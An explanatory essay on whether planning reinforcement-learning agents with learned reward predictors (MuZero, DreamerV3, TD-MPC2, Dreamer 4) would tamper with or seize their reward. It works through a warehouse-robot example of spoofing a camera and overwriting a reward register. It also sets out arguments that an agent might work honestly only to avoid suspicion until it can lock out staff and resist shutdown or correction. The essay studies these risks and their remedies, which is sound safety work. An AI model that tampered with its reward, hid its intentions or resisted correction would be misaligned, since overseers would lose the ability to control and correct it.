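# Planning agents with learned reward predictors, and whether they would seize control of their reward

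## Background: learned reward predictors, tampering and seizure

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, using rewards. The agent takes an action, receives an observation of its surroundings and a numerical reward, and then acts again. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Most algorithms discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by γ^*k*, where γ is a number below 1. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight when γ = 0.99, while a reward only ten steps away keeps about a thousandth when γ = 0.5. The choice of γ therefore determines how far ahead the agent benefits from planning.

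In a real installation, the reward comes from a reward-providing process made up of sensors, a program, computer memory and often people, though textbooks mostly take the reward as given. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the process sends to the agent and the only one used in training.

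Some agents plan. They learn a world model, a neural network that predicts what follows from an action, and they compare courses of action by running them through it. Such a model usually works on a compressed summary of the situation, a vector of numbers known as the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action. A chain of these predictions, made without moving anything in the real environment, is an imagined rollout. Two further network outputs turn the rollout into a score. The reward head predicts the immediate reward of a latent state, or of an action taken in it, and the value head predicts the discounted sum of all the rewards that would follow from a latent state. A rollout of *H* steps then scores

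r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + γ² r̂₂ + … + γ^(*H*−1) r̂_(*H*−1) + γ^*H* v̂_*H*

where each r̂ comes from the reward head and v̂ from the value head. MuZero, which searches over such rollouts when it picks a move, and Dreamer, which trains its policy on them, are the best-known agents of this kind.

Every term in that score is a prediction, so no actual reward enters it. The blog post *Reward Function Design* explains that complex, foresighted plans are judged by a learned value function, which training shapes to approximate the true reward, and that this approximation fails outside the range of the training data, where inventive plans lie. For an agent that has never interfered with its reward, a plan to do so is inventive in this sense, so the heads may not give it a high score even though it would increase the agent's actual reward.

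### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot's job is to keep a warehouse shelf stocked. A camera on the wall photographs the shelf once a minute. A computer beside the camera estimates from the picture whether the shelf is full, then writes a 1 if it is or a 0 if it isn't into a register, a slot in the computer's memory. The robot reads this number over the network as its reward. During training, the robot only carried boxes, and the number in the register was always correct.

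The robot can also earn an undeserved 1 without interfering with any of this machinery. If the program checks only the front row, the robot can fill that row and leave the rest of the shelf bare. The camera shows the shelf accurately, and the program runs as written but checks the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues call this "gaming" and distinguish it from tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in different terms, treating interference with the measurement ("wireheading") as one kind of reward hacking. The distinction matters in practice because a more careful scoring program can fix the front-row problem, but no scoring program helps against a robot that can reach the register.

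The robot could hold a photograph of a full shelf in front of the wall camera. This is a spoofed observation, because the program and the register work as before but on false input. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They also point out that this kind of tampering is tricky to define, since the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The photograph changes the relation between the picture and the boxes on the shelf, which are what the task is about. If the robot steers by the same camera, it loses sight of the shelf and of anyone walking up to it. A robot with its own camera avoids this problem.

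The robot could also write a 1 into the register directly. This is a reward-channel intervention, which changes the scoring program, its memory or its operator but not the camera's view. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents such interventions with the equation r = d(ř), where ř is the inner reward that the process computes, r is the only reward the agent sees, and d is whatever has happened to the signal on the way. In an intact warehouse d changes nothing, but after the overwrite it returns 1 for every ř. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learners, similarly contains a grid world where an agent that visits a certain tile can replace all its later rewards with the largest number the software allows, about 10^16. The robot also interferes with the channel if it tries to preserve a fault in the scoring program by avoiding the technician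 who has come to correct it.

These two tricks differ in how closely they resemble a learned reward head's training data. The photograph produces a camera image much like the ones that came with a reward of 1 throughout training, but the data contains nothing like a robot with its gripper on the keyboard in front of an empty shelf.

The last possibility is reward seizure, in which the robot locks the room, takes over the computer and its power supply, and keeps the staff out so that the 1s keep arriving.

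### From tampering to seizure

The argument that a capable agent would go that far starts from the agent's goal of maximising expected return. Such an agent prefers a reward of 1 at every step to an occasional 1, and tampering yields a 1 at every step for as long as it lasts. Once the agent has tampered, only an interruption can lower its return, so anything that makes interruption less likely raises its expected return. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, writing in The Conversation, add that the risk never falls to zero, since asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference could still damage the camera, and more energy always provides a little more protection. They argue that this puts the agent in competition with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument that doesn't require a reward signal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on his book *Superintelligence*,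 summarises him as saying that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping.

Tampering would not impair an agent's reasoning, so an agent with its reward at the maximum would go on choosing effective actions. One of these might be to eliminate the person who could take the photograph off the camera. A 1954 experiment, which Everitt and colleagues retell, gives some support to the opposite view, that the agent would do nothing more. Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. But a rat that forgets to eat loses all its later reward, so it has done badly as measured by its return. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news article on Cohen's work, likewise contrasts such an agent with a heroin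 addict.

Whether the robot gets more reward by sitting idle or by securing the room first depends on the discount. Suppose it averages a reward of 0.3 per step by filling shelves honestly and gets 1 per step once it has overwritten the register. If it overwrites the register and sits idle, there is a 5% chance at each step that the staff notice and switch it off for good. If it first spends 20 steps securing the room, that chance drops to 0.1%. During those 20 steps it gets no reward and, to keep the sums easy, runs no risk. The expected returns are then as follows.

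| Discount γ | Fill the shelf honestly | Overwrite and sit idle | Secure the room, then overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30 | 16.8 | 74.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.000002 |

The figures are invented, but their ordering is instructive. The short-sighted robot tampers at once, causing a minor and obvious problem, and the staff switch it off. The far-sighted robot would tamper only if it could secure the room. Otherwise it would keep filling the shelf, because honest work earns more reward than tampering that the staff can stop. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise argues, in general terms, that an agent that expects to be shut down if discovered would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over, and might earn ordinary reward in the meantime only to avoid suspicion. If that is right, a long record of honest work is weak evidence that such an agent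 would not seize control.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out a special case exactly. Their agent has a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite its inputs, including its reward. The environment can also replace the agent's program with a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output a reward of 0. The original program, if it acts optimally, always sets the box to output a reward of 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is in place, so an agent that maximises reward behaves the same as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

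This is a toy example with only two possible programs, and Ring and Orseau describe their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. They assume that the agent begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and has already explored enough to become confident that the delusion box exists. By their calculation, the agent starts using the box no later than when its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the reward it expects without the box. For the robot, with r̄ = 0.3, that threshold is 59%. The assumption matters a good deal for learned predictors, because a robot that has only ever carried boxes has done no such exploring, and nothing guarantees that its network contains the hypothesis at all.

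Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objects to this whole family of arguments. He says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that the urge to depose one's masters is a product of human evolution. The seizure argument doesn't depend on such an urge, because an agent that maximises its return would guard the computer anyway. But it does require an agent that really maximises long-run expected reward, whereas a planner with learned heads maximises the output of those heads.

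### Four conditions

Before such a planner seizes its reward, all four of the following must hold.

1. The world model predicts the tampered outcome. An imagined rollout in which the robot types a 1 into the register has to end somewhere different from a rollout in which it taps on a blank wall. A model that has boiled the warehouse down to boxes and shelf space may have no trace of the register in its latent state, and then the two rollouts come out the same. The published algorithms bear on this, since they fix what the model must learn to predict. So do tests that look inside trained models for a representation of the process that provides reward.

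2. The heads score that outcome highly, and higher than honest work. In the robot's training data a full shelf and a 1 in the register always came together, so the data fit a head that tracks the shelf and a head that tracks the register equally well. Formal theory asks which of the two a rational learner should believe, and Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an advanced agent would take both seriously and run a test. What trained networks do is a matter for experiment: show a predictor a spoofed observation, or a reward-channel intervention that was absent from its training, and read off the score.

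3. The search, or the training in imagination, finds the plan. Opening the cabinet and typing the right value takes many steps, nearly all of them unrewarded, and a search that spends its effort on promising first moves may never reach the last one. A very thorough search has the opposite fault. It turns up any sequence that scores well, including those that score well only because the model is wrong about them, which is known as model exploitation. The robot might then go to great trouble over a tampering plan that yields nothing. Experiments in which agents have the chance to tamper while they learn bear on this condition. So does the observed behaviour of agents built on large pretrained models, which may know from their training text how scoring programs work and need not stumble on the idea.

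4. The planning horizon makes protection pay. In the table above, the entire difference between a robot that sits idle and one that secures the room comes from γ. *Superintelligence 12* likewise lists short time horizons among the things that make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. A γ close to 1 is not enough by itself, however. An imagined rollout may cover only a few steps, in which case the value head has to supply the rest of the future, and a value head that has never met an interruption may put no price on one. The evidence here is mostly formal, and there may be a reason for that: Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, hold that tests of sufficiently capable long-term planners are unlikely to bring dangerous tendencies to light. They also hold that the incentive to thwart human control arises for long-term planning agents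 in general, whether or not they learn from reward. A robot with an honest register could thus have grounds to guard it too.

The second condition is hardest to meet for the first act of tampering, when the score depends entirely on how the heads generalise. But many agents keep learning while they work. If the robot accidentally bumps the keyboard and a 1 appears over an empty shelf, the next online update (a round of training on fresh experience) pushes the reward head towards a high score for that situation. The score that a frozen predictor gives to tampered states is therefore a poor guide to what the same predictor would output after training on such an accident.

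## What the algorithms show: where predicted reward enters MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2

MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2 all train a reward head on recorded rewards, but they differ in when they plan and in what their world models have to predict. MuZero and TD-MPC2 search through imagined rollouts before every action, whereas Dreamer uses imagined rollouts during training and then acts without looking ahead. These differences determine which head would have to give a tampering plan a high score, and when.

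### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learned three board games and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. It has three networks. The representation network turns recent observations (in Atari, the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them) into a latent state. The dynamics network takes a latent state and a candidate action and outputs the next latent state and, through its reward head, the immediate reward. The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action.

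Training starts from a stretch of recorded play. The representation network encodes the observations at its beginning, and the dynamics network steps forward *K* = 5 times using the actions the agent really took. The loss compares the predictions at each step with their targets:

Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, r̂ₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, v̂ₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, p̂ₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

Here u is the recorded reward, z is a target for the value, and π is the set of move probabilities that the agent's search produced at that point. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. In Atari, the value target is

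zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁹uₜ₊₁₀ + γ¹⁰νₜ₊₁₀

with γ = 0.997, where ν is the search's own estimate of the value ten steps later. Recorded reward therefore enters training twice, as the target for the reward head and as the first ten terms of the target for the value head. No term asks the latent state to reproduce the screen, which makes this a value-equivalent model. Whether its latent states nevertheless represent a camera or a register is a question for tests of trained models.

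Board games are different because they have no intermediate rewards. Each game ends with a result of −1, 0 or +1, the discount is 1, and Schrittwieser and colleagues leave the reward term out of the loss. The value head learns to predict the final result directly. When MuZero plays Go, its search therefore uses the value head and the policy but not predicted reward.

Before each move MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures one node at a time. It runs 50 simulations per search in Atari and 800 in board games. Each simulation starts from the present latent state and moves down the tree, at each node taking the action with the highest

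Q̄ + c · P · √N_all / (1 + N)

Q̄ is the average score of earlier simulations that took this action, rescaled so that the lowest score in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. P is the policy's probability for the action, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_all is the total number of tries across all actions at the node, and c is about 1.25. When a simulation reaches an untried action, it calls the networks once, adds a node, and passes a score back up the path. The score is the sum of the predicted rewards along the path and the discounted value of the new node. After the search, the agent picks a move with probability proportional to the number of times the search tried it.

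The policy's probabilities strongly influence which actions the search tries. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root of the tree. Further down, it relies on the policy to give them low probabilities, and Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training data. The same should hold for a legal action that the warehouse robot has never taken. If the policy gives "pick up the photograph" a probability of 0.001, the second term of the formula is only 0.009 after 50 simulations and 0.036 after 800. As long as any familiar action has a rescaled average above that, the search won't try picking up the photograph, so it might never do so, however highly the robot's heads would score the result. MuZero's board-game training adds random noise to these probabilities, and similar noise would occasionally lead the search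 to try the action.

The heads also limit how large a reward they can predict. In Atari, the reward head spreads its prediction over 601 bins on a compressed scale, and the top bin corresponds to a reward of about 58,700, far below the 10^16 that an agent in the AIXIjs demonstration can write into its own reward. But the cap does little to discourage tampering, since a tampering plan only has to score higher than honest work.

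### A search worked by hand

Suppose the robot plans three steps ahead with γ = 0.9. It can pick up a box, carry it over and place it on the shelf. The heads correctly predict rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for this plan, followed by a value of 5. Or it can pick up the photograph, hang it in front of the camera and leave it there. If the reward head responds to the camera's image, it predicts rewards of 0, 1 and 1 for this plan. The plan's score then also depends on the value that the value head predicts for the final state, where the shelf is bare and the photograph blocks the camera's view of it.

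| Plan | Predicted rewards | Final value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the shelf | 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.81 + 0.729 × 5 = 4.455 |
| Photograph, only the reward head fooled | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |
| Photograph, both heads fooled | 0, 1, 1 | 5 | 1.71 + 0.729 × 5 = 5.355 |

The reward head's error is the same in both photograph rows, but the robot prefers the photograph only in the last one. Any predicted value above 3.77 is enough to produce that preference. With rewards of at most 1, the reward head could never produce it by itself, because even three predicted rewards of 1 add up to only 2.71 after discounting. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 at this discount, so a value head that predicted 10 would give the photograph a score of 7.29, enough for the robot to prefer it, even if the reward head predicted zero reward at every step. A test that checks only how a reward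 head responds to tampered states therefore leaves out the part of the score that can matter most.

A tree search doesn't reach these totals immediately. Suppose both heads predict falsely high values once the photograph is hanging, but the value head gives only 2 when the robot is merely holding it. The first simulation to try the photograph stops there and returns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The second reaches the hanging step and returns 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.95, and the third completes the plan and returns 5.355. MuZero averages these scores, so after three simulations the photograph's score is 4.035, still below the shelf's 4.455. If later simulations also return 5.355, the photograph overtakes the shelf on the fifth. This can't happen if the search stops trying the photograph after the first low score.

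The actual reward would favour the photograph much more strongly. The program that reads the camera would continue writing 1s, and if nobody took the photograph down, the robot's observed return would be 9.0. The second row of the table therefore gives the wrong reward for the robot, and that error keeps the robot working.

MuZero's own settings give the value head even more weight. At γ = 0.997, a steady reward of 1 per step has a total discounted value of 333, and the first five steps contribute just under 5 of it. Planning only requires comparing scores, though, so the reward head's predictions can still determine the choice between two plans that end in similar situations. A tampering plan ends in a situation unlike anything in the training data, and the choice then depends heavily on the value head's estimate.

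### DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Its latent state combines h, a running memory that a recurrent network updates from the previous latent state and action, with z, a representation of the present moment. When there is a real observation, an encoder produces z from h and the observation. An imagined rollout has no observations, so a dynamics predictor estimates z from h alone.

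Three outputs read this latent state. A decoder reconstructs the observation x, a reward head predicts the reward r, and a continuation head predicts a flag c, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. The loss for the world model is

−ln p(x | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) − ln p(c | h, z) + max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) + 0.1 · max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The first three terms penalise the outputs for giving low probability to what happened. The other two measure the gap between the encoder's distribution q over z and the dynamics predictor's distribution p. A term does not train whatever is inside sg, so the fourth term trains the predictor to match the encoder, and the fifth, which has a tenth of the weight, trains the encoder to be easier to predict. Neither of these two terms affects training once the gap falls below 1.

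DreamerV3's decoder makes it a reconstruction-based model. Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction term or the reward and value predictions from shaping the latent states, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction. A MuZero-style agent has no reconstruction term.

DreamerV3 learns its behaviour from imagined rollouts. Each starts from a recorded situation and covers 16 latent states (the paper's table of settings gives a horizon of 15, which is the number of steps between them). The policy, which the paper calls the actor, chooses the actions. The value head, or critic, learns to predict a return computed backwards from the end of the rollout:

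Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁], with the last R equal to the last v

where γ = 0.997 and λ = 0.95. The rewards and continuation flags in this formula are predictions. The update then makes an action more likely if its return came out above the value head's estimate and less likely if it came out below. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it simply samples from the trained actor "without lookahead planning".

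In the warehouse, such an agent could learn to use the photograph without ever touching it. The actor would have to try the photograph in imagination, and the world model would have to predict the resulting picture. If the reward and value heads both gave that picture too high a score, the imagined return of 5.355 would exceed the 4.455 that the value head predicted for honest work, and the update would make the actor more likely to use the photograph. If only the reward head did so, the return would be 1.71, and the update would make the actor less likely to use it.

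The value head matters at least as much in DreamerV3 as in MuZero. With a constant reward of 1, the 15 predicted rewards supply only about 3% of the return at the start of a rollout, because γ is close to 1 and λ mixes in value estimates at every step. DreamerV3 also trains the value head on replayed experience, at 0.3 of the normal weight, so the value head also learns from recorded rewards, but only in situations the agent has been in.

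Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialised reward and value heads could predict large rewards at the start of training, before they had any relevant data, and that this delayed learning. They solved the problem by setting the final layer's weights to zero, so that both heads initially predict zero. Once training has changed the weights, however, this initialisation no longer guarantees a low prediction for a situation that the data never covered.

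The agent accounts for being switched off through the continuation head. A predicted flag of 0 removes all later rewards from the return, so an accurate head would give the robot a reason to avoid interruption. But if the staff have never switched the robot off during training, every flag in its data is 1, and the data contain no evidence that tampering could lead to a shutdown. MuZero has no such output. It treats the end of an episode as a state that repeats forever, and the value head has to learn that state's value.

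### TD-MPC2

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) built TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, where actions are quantities such as joint torques. They tested it on 104 simulated tasks and trained a larger version on 80 tasks at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, still ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists deployment reliability and transfer between tasks as open problems.

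An encoder h turns the observation s into a latent state z, and a dynamics network predicts the next latent state z′. A reward head, a value head and a policy complete the model. The value head takes an action as well as a latent state, and predicts the return from taking that action. All parts except the policy learn by minimising

Σₜ λᵗ [ ‖z′ₜ − sg(h(s′ₜ))‖² + CE(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + CE(q̂ₜ, qₜ) ]

over short stretches of recorded experience, where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, and λ gives later steps less weight. The value target qₜ is the recorded reward plus γ times the value head's own estimate for the next step.

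The first term requires the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next real observation. MuZero's loss has no such term, so TD-MPC2's model must predict more than MuZero's. DreamerV3 trains its dynamics predictor in a similar way, but unlike DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 has no decoder, so its encoder can discard details that a reconstruction would need. Hansen and colleagues chose this design because predicting raw observations accurately over many steps is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control.

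To choose an action, TD-MPC2 searches over action sequences, starting from its previous solution shifted by one step. It samples some sequences from a normal distribution for each step, takes others from the policy, and runs them all through the dynamics network. It scores each sequence by the discounted predicted rewards plus the discounted value at the end, then moves the distributions towards the sequences that scored well. After repeating this a fixed number of times, it carries out only the first action before planning again.

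TD-MPC2 scores whole sequences, so a low value for merely holding the photograph wouldn't rule out the plan. The plan would score 1.71 or 5.355 as soon as the sampler produced it. But the sampler seems unlikely to produce such a long series of exact arm movements when both the policy and the previous plan steer it towards the boxes.

Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that planning over a short horizon finds only locally good solutions, and they rely on the value head to account for everything beyond that horizon. To keep the value estimates from being too high, they train five value functions and compute each target from the lower of two picked at random. This precaution applies to situations in the agent's recorded experience, so it has no direct effect on the value of a tampered state that never occurs there.

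### What Dreamer 4 changed

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, took Dreamer in a different direction. Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and crafting tools, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It doesn't interact with the game at all during training, which has three phases:

1. A tokenizer learns to compress the video into latent states and reconstruct it, and a large transformer network learns to predict how those states change with the player's actions.
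2. A policy head learns to imitate the human players, while a reward head learns to predict rewards for 20 tasks. The rewards are labels that the researchers derived from a log of events in the recordings.
3. The policy improves on imagined rollouts, with γ = 0.997, while the transformer and reward head stay fixed. The stated aim is "to maximize the learned reward model".

Actual reward now enters only through the reward head. The value head learns entirely from predicted rewards and its own later estimates, without DreamerV3's additional training on recorded rewards, so any error in the reward head carries over to the value head. The agent isn't updated online, so new experience can't correct the error. It also means the agent can't learn to tamper with its reward by doing so accidentally during deployment. The finished agent doesn't need a reward signal to play, so tampering with one wouldn't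 change its behaviour unless training resumed.

Two features of the third phase discourage unusual plans. The first is that the update depends only on whether an imagined action did better or worse than expected, not by how much, so an enormous predicted reward has no more effect than a modest improvement. The second is a penalty for moving the policy away from the imitation of human players that it started from. If the people in the recordings never interfered with their score, this penalty discourages a plan to do so, whatever the heads predict, but a consistent advantage in imagination could outweigh it.

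Hafner and colleagues also tried to keep success from being too common in imagined rollouts. Half of the training data consists of recordings in which a player completes one of the tasks, which gives the reward head more examples to learn from. The researchers left these recordings out when training the transformer to predict the game, to avoid "optimistic generations". Items in the player's inventory are still sometimes unclear or change over time in imagined play. Since many of the tasks consist of obtaining an item, a rollout in which one appeared by mistake could receive unearned predicted reward, which would be a case of model exploitation.

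The Dreamer 4 agent found diamonds in 0.7% of its hour-long test episodes and made an iron pickaxe in 29%. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that now also covers Dreamer 4, attributes the success of training purely in imagination to a more expressive world model and a large, varied set of recordings, but notes that the model is slower to sample from than earlier ones. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) makes a more limited change by putting a transformer into DreamerV3, whose recurrent network may not retain information long enough for long tasks.

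### The dispute over whether such agents optimise reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is a training signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. On this view, training doesn't by itself produce an agent that seeks reward, and an agent that has never happened to tamper with its reward hasn't been trained to do so. In later comments Turner conceded an exception for systems in which most of the optimisation comes from search on explicit reward. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, holds that tree search does optimise the reward signal, which would make MuZero a counterexample. *Reward Function Design* takes a third position, that planners optimise a learned value function rather than the reward.

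Part of this disagreement is about how much the search contributes. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured this by removing search from different parts of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go on a small board and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It scaled the scores so that an untrained policy got 0% and the full agent got 100%. Every version looked at least one step ahead when computing training targets for its policy.

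| Where MuZero uses its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets for the policy | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

These results support Gwern's position as an account of training. Full search during training nearly doubles the median score, even when the finished agent doesn't search, because it supplies better targets for the policy and more informative experience. The policy then retains much of what the search found. The results give his position less support as an account of the finished agent, since switching off search after training lowers the score on the median task by only about 10 points. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Go is a poor example of search on reward, because the original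 MuZero predicts no rewards in board games, so its search can only optimise the value head's forecast of the result.

Turner's concession covers systems where "most" of the optimisation comes from search on explicit reward, and it is unclear whether MuZero qualifies. Full search accounts for 53 of the 100 points on the median task, and the version without it still looks one step ahead. But much of what the search adds up is predicted value, and explicit reward makes up only the first few terms. Turner's original argument fits DreamerV3 better in one respect, because its actor learns by having successful actions reinforced and then acts without search. However, that reinforcement comes from predicted rewards in imagined rollouts, so an actor could happen to tamper in imagination, and training could strengthen the habit before the agent had interfered with anything real.

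Another experiment by Hamrick and colleagues supports the third position. They replaced trained agents' learned model with a perfect simulator of the environment, and their tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action at a node however unlikely the policy is to take it. The value head was then the only learned part the search used. Performance collapsed, though a perfect simulator should have helped if search simply optimised actual reward. In Sokoban, an agent that tried all five possible actions and took the one with the highest value did much worse than one that followed its policy without searching. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value head makes larger errors on actions the policy rarely takes.

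Tampering is an extreme case of such an action for an agent that has never tried it. A wide search would choose it if the value head overrated it, but would just as readily choose a harmless, useless action that the head overrated more. A search guided by the policy would probably try neither. Searching longer with the usual method didn't make the agents much better either. With 625 simulations per move and the learned model, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal search, possibly because errors in the model accumulated.

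These experiments are several years old, and most used games or simulated robots in which the agent met much the same situations in training and testing. They are better evidence that the three positions apply to different parts of an agent than of how large each part would be in a modern agent. Search maximizes the output of the heads and improves the policy, which can then work without much of the search.

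How closely that output follows the actual reward depends on the agent's experience, so the third position can turn into Gwern's. Suppose a photograph of a full shelf accidentally falls in front of the warehouse camera and stays there for ten steps, each of which earns a recorded reward of 1. With MuZero's ten-step value target and γ = 0.9, those rewards alone make the target at the start of the accident at least 6.5, which is more than the 3.77 the photograph needed to beat honest work. One accident might not move the value head that far, since it is a single example among many, but repeated training on it would push the prediction in that direction. The search would then favour the photograph because it does produce reward.

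## Formal theory: which tampering incentives a learned reward function removes

An accidental photograph can lead a planner to score photographs higher, because the heads learn from the number the register delivered. Everitt and colleagues analyse a different way of scoring plans, under which an agent would gain nothing by changing the program that computes its reward, however capable it became. MuZero and Dreamer closely resemble that design, which raises the question of whether they share its protection.

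The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. The agent can have an incentive to change something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. In the warehouse, one path runs from the robot's action through the shelf to the reward, and another runs through the scoring program. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

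### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, from tampering with that program's inputs. Function tampering includes changing the program's code or output, or corrupting the feedback people use to correct it. Overwriting the register is therefore function tampering. Hanging up the photograph is input tampering. The two terms correspond closely to reward-channel interventions and spoofed observations, respectively.

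Their running example is a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds about by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area. At each step the agent receives

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The two parameters are tiles on the grid, and stepping on one flips it between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start with the wrong values, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it gets 2 per step, while the intended reward function would give 0.

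In the version for input tampering, the agent can see only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The best plan is to cover all four visible tiles with fakes and then go to the goal area, even though the program that counts the diamonds works correctly throughout.

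### Scoring the future with the present function

An ordinary agent choosing an action at step *k* maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at step *t*, Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step, and *m* is the last step. Current-reward-function optimisation replaces every later function with the one the agent has now:

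R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(S_m; Θₖ)

Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it in 2007 for a program that could rewrite any part of its own code, including its reward function. It works because Θₖ is already in place when the agent acts. The agent can still change Θₖ₊₁ and later values, but the sum doesn't include them, so changing them doesn't directly raise the score.

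An indirect incentive can remain, because the agent's later actions will serve whatever reward function it has then. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect its present function. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues call it "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. Their alternative is a "TI-ignoring" agent, which plans as if its present function would govern all its later choices. It has no reason to go around the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds. Both agents satisfy the definition of current-reward-function optimisation, but only the TI-ignoring one lets its designers fix a mistake in the function.

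Even for the TI-ignoring agent, the result depends on two assumptions. The reward must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force, and the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if people or other machines can read the reward function. The agent might then alter the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

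### Dewey's agents and the delusion box

Daniel Dewey proposed a closely related design, the observation-utility maximiser, in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Demski and Garrabrant explain it in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with a box that issues rewards according to what is happening. An agent that wants high output from the box has a reason to take control of it. An observation-utility maximiser instead uses the current box to score the expected outcome of each plan. A plan to hack the box gets a low score, because its outcome is poor by the box's present standards. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that an advanced reward maximiser would work against one safeguard after another, whereas with this change "the problem vanishes".

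The incentive to tamper with the box itself vanishes, but the agent can still control what goes into it. Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with a delusion box: one that maximised reward, one that pursued a goal, one that tried to predict its inputs and one that sought knowledge. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as intended. A delusion box can supply a reward of 1, a picture of a finished task or an easily predicted signal, but the agent learns nothing about the outside world from it. According to the *delusion box* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, the general reason is that a reinforcement learner's utility depends only on its inputs. A fixed utility function over camera pictures has the same weakness.

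Everitt and colleagues consider two remedies, the first of which is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The warehouse program would then have a record of the robot picking up the photograph, and could withhold reward for the pictures that followed. They show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, since the function can reward following that policy. On the grid, it would give reward only if the agent stepped up, then right, then stopped. They concede that this has little practical use, because programming the policy directly would usually be easier.

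The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. After hanging up the photograph, the robot still believes that the shelf is bare, so it gets no reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* likewise concludes that agents whose utility depends on their internal representation of the environment would stay out of the delusion box. The drawback is that somebody has to specify the utility function by hand.

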